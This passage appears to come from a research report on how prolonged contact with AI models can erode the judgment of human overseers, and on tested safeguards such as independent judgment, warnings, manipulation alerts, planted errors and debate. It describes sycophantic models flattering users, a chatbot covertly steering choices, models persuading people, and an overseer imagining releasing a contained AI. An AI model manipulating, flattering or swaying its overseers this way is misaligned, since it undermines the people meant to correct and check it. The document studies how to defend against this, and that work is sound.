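A gradual change of opinion is much harder for other people to notice than a psychotic episode, and it can affect far more overseers. The best evidence of this comes from a trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned participants to them.

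People liked the warm versions less as time went on but became more attached to them. In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. People who used the warm versions were sadder when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Across all versions, about 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

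People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the chatbot, and the warmest version put some of them off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the moderately warm version.

After a month, people who had used the warm versions were also more inclined to think that AI systems in general really are conscious, scoring 4.9 points out of 100 higher than those who had used the cold ones. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. It therefore seems to have taken repeated use to change this belief, although Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

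People who used the warm versions saw the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points. This difference appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed much the same. The trial can't show that anyone's beliefs became less accurate, since there is no agreed test of whether an AI is conscious. An evaluator who has come to see a model as a friend might give it the benefit of the doubt after a failed test, but nobody has studied whether this happens.

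Small daily effects can add up even if each one fades. Suppose that each day of work with a model adds 0.1 points of unjustified trust to an engineer's trust in it, on a 100-point scale, and that 2 percent of the accumulated excess fades each day. The excess will level off at 0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5 points. After 20 working days it will have reached only about 1.7 points, so a month-long trial would measure about a third of the eventual effect. These numbers are invented, and real engineers also see the model fail, which could lower their trust by more than 0.1 points in a day.

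A 5-point change can matter if many people share it. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each approve a model if their confidence in its safety is above 50 out of 100. Their confidence follows a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 370 of them approve. If everyone's confidence rises by 5 points, 500 approve. The extra 130 approvals would come from people who seem well and whose opinions have hardly changed.

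Hospital records and company statistics would not show a change like this, because they cover only people in crisis or conversations that are plainly abnormal. To detect it, a laboratory would have to record its reviewers' opinions before they started using a model and compare them with the evidence months later. Comparing reviewers with one another would not be enough if they all use the same model.

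## Reported cases among people who build, fund and test AI

A few people who work in or around the AI industry have described how a chatbot changed their views, or have worried colleagues with what they wrote after using one. These cases resemble the situation of overseers more closely than most experiments do, but the evidence comes mainly from news reports and the people's own accounts.

### A tester who concluded that a chatbot was sentient

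Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. He was testing whether LaMDA, an experimental Google chatbot system, showed prejudice, for example against particular religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). He began talking to it in autumn 2021. During a conversation about religion, he noticed replies about the chatbot's own rights and personhood and decided to ask more about them, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life*. He told the newspaper that if he hadn't known what LaMDA was, he would have taken it for a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics.

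According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Lemoine transcribed nine conversations between LaMDA and Google researchers and submitted an argument to the company that the system was sentient. The memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, was more cautious, saying that nobody could answer the question definitively yet but that people should take it seriously. Google put Lemoine on leave in June 2022 and fired him the next month. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, the company called the claims "wholly unfounded" and accused him of repeatedly breaking its data security policies. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that almost all AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong.

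The transcript that Lemoine (2022) published is weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. He and a collaborator combined several sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies. Early on, Lemoine said he assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked if that was true, and LaMDA agreed. A sycophantic system might have agreed just as readily with the opposite assumption, so a fair test would have included conversations that started from that assumption.

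It is unclear how far the conversations changed Lemoine's mind. Harrison Dupré reports him saying that his beliefs about LaMDA rest on religion, not science, and TechTarget notes that he identifies as a Christian mystic. A tester with different religious views might not have drawn the same conclusion from the same replies. Lemoine still held his belief when Futurism interviewed him after he left Google. Guterl (2022) wrote in *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* that Lemoine did not come across as disconnected from reality.

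The case shows that an evaluator can know what a language model is and still come to see it as a person. Google had assigned Lemoine to assess LaMDA's prejudices, and the case doesn't show that he did this badly.

### Expert users who grew attached to a chatbot

In January 2023, a member of the online forum LessWrong published *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*. The writer had worked in AI research and development, studied AI safety for a few years, and held a low opinion of recent language models. After long conversations with a character played by a language model, the writer fell in love with the character, imagined improving its abilities, and debated with it whether containing it was ethical. The writer thought they might have voluntarily let it out if it had been a truly general AI.

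This account describes almost exactly what a laboratory would fear in an overseer, because the writer became attached to an AI despite already believing that advanced AI was the greatest danger facing humanity. But nobody asked them to release anything, so the most worrying part is a guess about what they would have done. The post also came before GPT-4, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Mind Hacked by AI* points out, so the attachment didn't depend on a model that could argue as well as current ones can.

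One reader who had spent hundreds of hours with language models partly blamed the chat window for the attachment they felt, because it looks exactly like a conversation with a person. The feeling weakened in interfaces where the reader could write into the model's text and see several continuations. Evaluators who sample many answers to the same prompt may get some of this protection without trying, but an engineer who works through a chat window all day would not.

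People who have become attached to a model may also be poor judges of whether they need protection from it. A commenter on another forum post, Alice Blair's *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, objected to leaving that decision to Blair, who might already have been exposed to stronger models. Someone replied that it is hard to balance benefiting from smarter assistants with not being duped by them.

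### An investor's posts about a hidden organisation

In July 2025, a venture capitalist with investments in OpenAI alarmed others in the technology industry with a series of posts. He claimed to have used ChatGPT to uncover a "non-government agency" that had harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" 12 others (Wilkins, 2025, *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned*). A software engineer who had worked at Apple and Twitter urged the investor's friends or family to check on him. The investor did not respond to Wilkins's request for comment.

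The posts can't establish that ChatGPT caused a breakdown, though some press coverage treated it as the cause, and they are no basis for judging anyone's health. He may have suspected that such an organisation existed before he opened ChatGPT, or the chatbot may have suggested it. Only the full chat logs could settle that, as they partly did for the 19 people whose delusional conversations researchers analysed. The case has little direct bearing on oversight, because an investor has much less say than a company's staff over how it trains or tests a model. It mainly shows that someone with close ties to the industry can present a chatbot's output as a discovery about the world.

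### Testers whom OpenAI overruled

In April 2025, OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in-house experts spend a lot of time talking to each new version before release, in what staff call "vibe checks". The concerns they raised about this version were about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of these testers explicitly reported it.

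The other evidence favoured release. The model did well on automated tests, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company started the release on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI, which later called the release "the wrong call", changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

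Users' liking for agreeable answers may have affected this update twice. Developers had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' approval then helped to justify the release. The managers who decided this could have been misled without ever talking to the model, because they saw favourable figures from people who had enjoyed using it.

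This failure differed from Lemoine's case because the testers' judgment was sound, but the organisation gave it too little weight. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the experts. Training testers to resist flattery would not have fixed this problem by itself.

The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. As an invented example, suppose that one update in ten is seriously flawed, and that testers feel uneasy about three quarters of the flawed updates and a quarter of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 25 percent chance of being seriously flawed, up from 10 percent. It is still probably fine, but delaying it is worthwhile if releasing a flawed update does more than three times as much harm as delaying a good one. To calculate real figures, OpenAI would have to count how often its testers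 had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

Managers sometimes put pressure on testers more openly. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the colleagues defending the system win, to avoid trouble later. Another had found a way into the backend of an AI weather system and could pause its sensors. He said the leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop. In 11 of the interviews, red-teaming came only after the software had been built, when fixing a fundamental flaw would be expensive.

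Ren and colleagues also found that working closely with developers could narrow what red-teamers looked for. One participant said that red-teamers who knew how a model was trained tended to look for faults where that knowledge led them to expect some, and became less creative. Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and the participants came from universities and government projects as well as companies. But the pressure they described came from managers and deadlines, so a laboratory could have the same problem with a model that never tried to persuade anyone.

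### What some Anthropic employees are said to believe

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a November article for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The employees argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control would be irrational, or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

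An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control of AI in public, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will to AI. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

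Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. In a February interview, for example, he had favoured handing "life-critical" decisions to AI and said society would need time to adapt. But according to Mills, he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

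This reporting does not show that contact with a model caused anyone's views, and there are other likely explanations. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects one thinks it would be good. Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, well before the current models existed. People who expect AI to become this powerful may also be more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies.

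Some of Anthropic's staff have said publicly that they are very afraid of the technology they are building. In September 2026, its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). These fears are compatible with the view Mills described, because someone can want a safe superintelligence to make decisions and still doubt that anyone will build one. They do count against the idea that working with Claude every day has simply made the company's staff complacent.

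### The strain of red-teaming and annotation

Red-teamers and annotators may also judge models differently because the work distresses them. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed models, and interviewed 22. Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger and "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values. One participant had read white supremacist blogs to learn their writing style so they could test a model. Some red-teamers felt worse about themselves the better they did the job, because success meant getting a model to produce something harmful.

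Most participants were coping better than these descriptions suggest. On average, they rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Only nine of the people surveyed did any red-teaming. Still, one interviewee said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" a person's judgment. This matters for oversight because an evaluator who has read a thousand violent replies may rate the next one more mildly than they would have on their first day.

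Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming can be harder on people than content moderation because red-teamers have to play someone malicious and help create the harmful material. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent distress. In one virtual-reality experiment, participants who had to give electric shocks to a character they knew was not real showed physical signs of stress, even when she communicated only by text. The signs were stronger when they could see and hear her. However, Pendse and colleagues note that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their work.

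*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* provides the most direct evidence that red-teaming can change what people believe. Twenty South Koreans who had attended regional universities, which many South Koreans look down on, spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots insult people like them. They had asked for the insults and knew a machine was writing them, but afterwards they were much more distressed (a rise of about 1.1 standard deviations), more conscious of stigma and less confident that other people valued their group. One participant reported passively accepting the discriminatory replies instead of contesting them, and two felt for a time that personal success was out of reach.

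Participants' self-esteem did not change significantly, though, and many felt empowered by protecting others from harmful AI. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering questions about discrimination twice. It is also unclear whether participants' beliefs became less accurate, because seeing how easily a chatbot produces these stereotypes may have taught them something true about how common the stereotypes are.

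Research on related jobs has similar limits. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compares American content moderators with people who did technical support or data labelling, and warns that its results don't show that moderation causes mental health problems. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) cites studies in which content workers' personal beliefs and moral outlooks changed. It adds that crowdworkers have less access to support than employees do.

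If strain does affect annotators' choices, it could also affect the models trained on those choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, adapt the usual RLHF formula by letting an answer's score depend on the annotator's state s. The probability of preferring answer A to answer B becomes 1/(1 + e^−(r(A|s) − r(B|s))), and the reward model learns from the average over the states in the data. Lasting strain that pushes annotators in one direction would therefore cause a systematic error that collecting more ratings wouldn't correct.

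Suppose rested annotators prefer a measured answer to an intensely comforting one 55 percent of the time, and strained annotators prefer it 35 percent of the time. If half the ratings come from each group, the measured answer wins only 45 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the comforting one higher. Checking whether annotators agree wouldn't reveal the problem if they all work under the same conditions.

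Most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful material, with much less on people who rank ordinary answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the strain of labelling could be connected to how people rank answers if the same workers move between these tasks, but this is only a hypothesis. A company could test it by giving some annotators a week of harmless material before a ranking task and comparing their choices with those of colleagues who came straight from safety labelling.

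### What a case can prove

Lemoine's case shows that a technically trained tester can come to believe that a chatbot is sentient. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the testers who had similar conversations and didn't reach that conclusion. The rate matters to a laboratory, since one in 20 would be a serious problem but one in 20,000 would hardly affect its decisions. Journalists also have little reason to write about an evaluator who talked to a model for a year and kept the same opinions.

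Comparing AI workers with the general public wouldn't solve this, since people who choose to work in AI may already have unusual views about machines. Recording employees' opinions before they start using a model would help more, but comparing heavy users with light ones could still mislead if the employees who were already most enthusiastic used the models most.

People who work with a capable model every day see evidence that others don't, and some of them should probably change their views as a result. One way to tell whether an employee was persuaded by good reasons or by the model's influence is to ask whether they would still hold the belief if the same arguments had come from another source. A colleague could rewrite the model's arguments as an unsigned memo and show it to people who hadn't discussed the question with a model. If these readers found the arguments about as convincing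 as the employee did, the arguments probably explain the belief. If they didn't, the employee's trust in the model or attachment to it may have contributed, although the employee might also know something the readers don't.

The argument about self-driving cars does fairly well on this test, because anyone can make it and look up the accident statistics. It could still be wrong about government, because a lower accident rate doesn't determine who has the right to rule.

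Much of Lemoine's evidence consisted of LaMDA's statements about itself, and nobody would think a novel was sentient because it contained the same sentences. That comparison is not entirely fair to testimony, which counts because of who gives it, as when a patient tells a doctor that something hurts. A better test is whether the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. A language model trained on human writing could easily claim to be a person whether or not it was sentient.

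A belief that passes the test can still be false. In the experiments with doctors, wrong advice did about as much harm when it seemed to come from a human expert as when it seemed to come from an AI. People also can't reliably apply the test to themselves, because someone who has been persuaded will usually feel that the arguments would have convinced them anyway. More reliable evidence would come from readers who had not used the model, or from what the person wrote about the question before using it.

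## Safeguards that have been tested in experiments

A useful safeguard makes people reject more of an AI's wrong answers without making them reject its right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, found that interventions improved how appropriately people relied on AI in seven studies, had a negative effect in five and had no explicit effect in six. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that researchers have often measured reliance on good and bad advice separately. If a study measures only how people respond to bad advice, an intervention that makes them distrust all advice can appear to improve their judgment.

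### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest remedy is for the overseer to study the case and write down a verdict before seeing the AI's answer.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who decided before seeing the AI's recommendation were more accurate and copied fewer misleading recommendations, and almost all of their advantage came from cases where the AI was wrong. Trainees who saw a wrong recommendation first did worse than a group without AI. Deciding first may give people something to compare the AI's answer with. Or it may just commit them to their first idea, in which case they would resist good advice too.

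*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from answering before seeing the AI's opinion among 70 American physicians who worked on difficult written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. These results are compatible with those from the trainee teachers, because the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians and so gave them little bad advice to resist.

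This remedy can also fail, as the trial showed. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat. The model was told to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. An evaluator who wants a second opinion should keep their own verdict out of the conversation until the model has answered.

Deciding first added about a minute to a case that took ten or eleven minutes, or a minute and a half among physicians who followed the instructions. That is practical for one important decision but not for 10,000 transcripts. Dietz (2026) suggests a compromise in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. People first write down what a good answer must contain or avoid, and a language model then searches all the answers for those points. The model may reword a person's criterion but not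 add its own. An evaluator could use this method to define what would count as deception before reading any summary. Dietz has built a prototype but has not tested whether it improves people's judgment.

### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

Warnings are meant to make people more careful without changing the task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings stop people from picking up an AI's bias. In their earlier experiments, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it.

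Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether there were more dark or light cells. A supposed AI labelled the first 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60 to 40 mixture of colours. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants classified 25 more samples alone.

In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 percent were correct, and gave a third no figure. In the other two experiments, the warning was only that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often participants made mistakes on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong. The figure for the second experiment is an average of its two versions.

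| Experiment | Information given | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

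The results of the first two experiments are encouraging, but less so than they appear in the table. In the first, the group told that the AI was "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. It did not differ significantly from the group told "80% correct", so there is only weak evidence for quoting an error rate instead of an accuracy rate. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced mistakes across the whole task.

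The third experiment repeated the second, but the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants got 32 percent of these samples wrong, compared with 4 percent for people without AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people afterwards, because the warned group then did not differ significantly from the group that never had AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

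Some of the AI's bias also spread to new cases. When later shown samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, participants in the third experiment who had used the AI leaned towards its error more than those who hadn't. In the first two experiments, the warnings did not significantly reduce this tendency.

The experiments can't show whether the warnings also made people reject good advice, because the other samples were so easy that hardly anyone needed the AI's help with them. Reviewers can know how often a system fails without knowing which of its answers are wrong. The uninformed students in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate quite accurately, at 22 percent, and still followed its mistakes.

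Warnings have worked better against political persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a model instructed to change their views. Some first read that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60) and did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable protection.

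The same kind of suspicion can make people ignore a model that is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. The correction changed people's beliefs 28 percent less when they had first read a strong message that the model was biased against their political party. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, 22 percent of those who read this message abandoned it completely, compared with 34 percent of those who saw no message. A milder message, which mentioned bias without saying whom it favoured, weakened the correction significantly less. A laboratory's warning about a model should therefore probably describe specific faults the model has shown, without casting it as an opponent.

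Warnings do not always reduce an AI's influence. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had 2,582 people write about social questions with biased autocomplete suggestions (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and warning them before or afterwards did not reduce the shift. People may find it harder to discount an argument once they have written it as their own. If so, evaluators have a reason not to draft their conclusions with help from the model they are testing.

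### Forced reflection and delayed display

A cognitive forcing function makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. It might hide the AI's answer for a while, or require a reason for agreeing with it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". It describes earlier research in which asking people why an AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than giving them explanations did. People often found the most effective versions the most frustrating.

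*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) tested forced reflection in longer conversations. A chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation while steering some of their choices, for example by describing one option warmly and the other in a single flat sentence. A second model monitored the conversation and, for some participants, made a cartoon dog bark when it detected manipulation.

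| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert had a statistically significant effect. Briefing people in advance, with or without a writing exercise, did not significantly reduce how often they followed the chatbot. The trial had 30 people in each group, too few to show that requiring a reply made the alert worse, but its results don't justify the extra interruption. Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so the alert seems to have changed their choices without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation.

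Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to assess psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of the recommendations on their decisions, particularly among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking, who are also easier to persuade. Repeated alerts also tend to lose their effect, although changing their appearance can slow this. A reviewer who sees a pop-up 200 times a day may start to dismiss it as automatically as they approve the agent's requests.

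### Showing how uncertain the AI is

An interface can also show, in numbers or words, how confident the AI is in each answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) lists such displays among the main ways to reduce overreliance. Unlike an overall error rate, they could in principle direct the overseer to the answers most likely to be wrong.

In an invented example, a coding agent completes 1,000 tasks, gets 50 wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who checks those 100 will find 30 errors, compared with about five in 100 tasks chosen at random. But 20 errors remain among the 900 unmarked tasks, and the reviewer may check those less carefully, as the breast-screening readers seemed to when the AI gave no prompt. The display's usefulness also depends on how accurately the model estimates its own reliability. If annotators rewarded confident answers during training,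 that estimate may be too high.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved is a benefit, but the extra confidence could make it harder for a laboratory to notice the errors its reviewers still miss.

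### Planting known errors

A laboratory can give people who review mostly correct work more practice and feedback by inserting errors it already knows about.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A laboratory using planted errors would want to distinguish these problems, because the first group needs better tests and the second needs help interpreting the results.

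*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing AI judgment in science. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error, and asks for a review, once neutrally and once as an explicit audit. Using the same protocol with people would separate reviewers who can't find an error from those who could but don't look.

Planting errors might also work as a remedy, because reviewers need less evidence to reject an answer when errors are more common. If one answer in 500 is wrong, planting errors in another 2 percent lowers the likelihood ratio needed for rejection from 499 to about 44, so reviewers can act on smaller oddities. This works only if the planted errors resemble real ones and reviewers have a reason to catch them.

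Few experiments have tested whether regularly planting errors in the material people check keeps them alert. Planting a few wrong figures at the start of a task made no clear difference to crowdworkers checking emissions data. The practice also takes staff time, and someone must remove every planted error, because a planted security flaw that reached customers could be exploited.

### Training people to recognise persuasion

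Training is meant to prepare people for persuasive systems. Much of it draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that exposure to weakened arguments helps people resist stronger ones later, including some that the training didn't cover.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped participants identify it. But the training improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

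*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a more active lesson on 274 people. Half acted as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing replies that would score well. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without naming a cause, or recommended a hotel. The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent, but the confidence interval was wide, from 4 to 65 percent.

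Success rates fell for both the honest charity appeal and the dubious request for money, so some of the effect may have been resistance to requests in general. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity on average ($72 compared with $63) and less to the unexplained request ($43 compared with $61), which weakly suggests that they were better at telling the two apart. The test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether a course would still help an evaluator a year later.

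### Critics, judges and debate

Other AI systems can help overseers by criticising a model's work, judging it, or arguing the opposite case. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two equally capable models defend different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lies would be easier to expose than to defend. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

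Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes 2022 experiments in which short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the mistakes under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

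Later experiments used questions on which judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about Covid-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The final percentages correspond to about 53 correct judges out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, a difference that could easily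 be due to chance.

Pooling judges' verdicts after a debate improved accuracy, but having the judges discuss the debate did not. When the researchers weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence, group accuracy reached 65.3 percent. Confidence also predicted accuracy, unlike in the programming experiment. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident were right 75 percent of the time, though they made up only about a quarter of the sample. A laboratory could send the less confident verdicts for further review.

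Replacing the human judges with weaker models gave inconsistent results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A laboratory would have to test each AI judge before relying on it.

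A second model may also share the first one's faults. Dietz argues that when a judge has the same biases as the system it grades, a high score may mean only that the answer sounds like something a language model would write. Debate between two copies of one model has a similar weakness, since neither copy can point out an error that both fail to recognise. Using different models may help. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges right or wrong beliefs and had them discuss each debate. Discussion slightly lowered accuracy in panels of seven copies of one model, but raised it from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

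People may also trust the second model too readily. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers marked the same paper after being given a fictitious report on whether AI had written it. Teachers who saw a score of 87 percent gave the paper lower marks than those who saw 7 percent, even for its logical structure. An AI critic that wrongly calls a transcript deceptive could similarly affect how an evaluator reads the rest of it.

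The evidence on critics that help human reviewers is less direct. The model behind the barking dog is one example. Its alerts improved people's choices even though it disagreed with the experimenters' script on about a fifth of messages, mostly by raising extra alarms. But GPT-4's suggestions for checking its own answers did not help the freelancers who spent weeks researching them. A critic is probably most useful when it points to something the overseer can check, such as a line of code.

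### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Strength of evidence | People tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Moderate; helps mainly when the AI is wrong | Trainee teachers, physicians | About a minute per case; impractical for large volumes |
| Warnings | Mixed; strongest against political persuasion | Students, online participants | Very cheap, but can weaken good advice |
| Forced reflection | Mixed | Mostly online participants | Frustration and interruption |
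| Live alerts | Promising, from one small trial | Online participants | False alarms; may fade with repetition |
| Uncertainty displays | Weak | Users of decision aids | Less attention to unmarked answers |
| Planted errors | Useful for measurement; little tested as a remedy | Programmers, crowdworkers | Staff time; risk of leaving an error in place |
| Training | Moderate just after the lesson | Online participants | Lesson time; possible general distrust |
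| Debate with human judges | Moderate against consultancy; weaker against the judge working alone | Mostly non-experts online | Extra models and reading time |
| AI critics and judges | Mixed; depends on the model | Few people; many AI judges | Shared faults and misplaced trust |

Hardly any of these trials used overseers at AI laboratories, and few lasted more than one or two sessions. Professional evaluators might need some remedies less than the participants did, because they are already suspicious. They would also use the remedies for months, which is long enough to stop noticing a warning. Some promising changes have not been tested with overseers. One is limiting the length and speed of a model's replies, which removed its advantage over human debaters.

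### Testing a remedy on an evaluation team

A laboratory can fill part of this gap by testing its own staff. In a hypothetical test, an evaluation team prepares 200 transcripts and independently establishes the correct verdict for each. An AI assistant also gives a verdict on each transcript, and the team plants errors in 40 of the assistant's verdicts. Reviewers record a first verdict, see the assistant's, and then give a final one.

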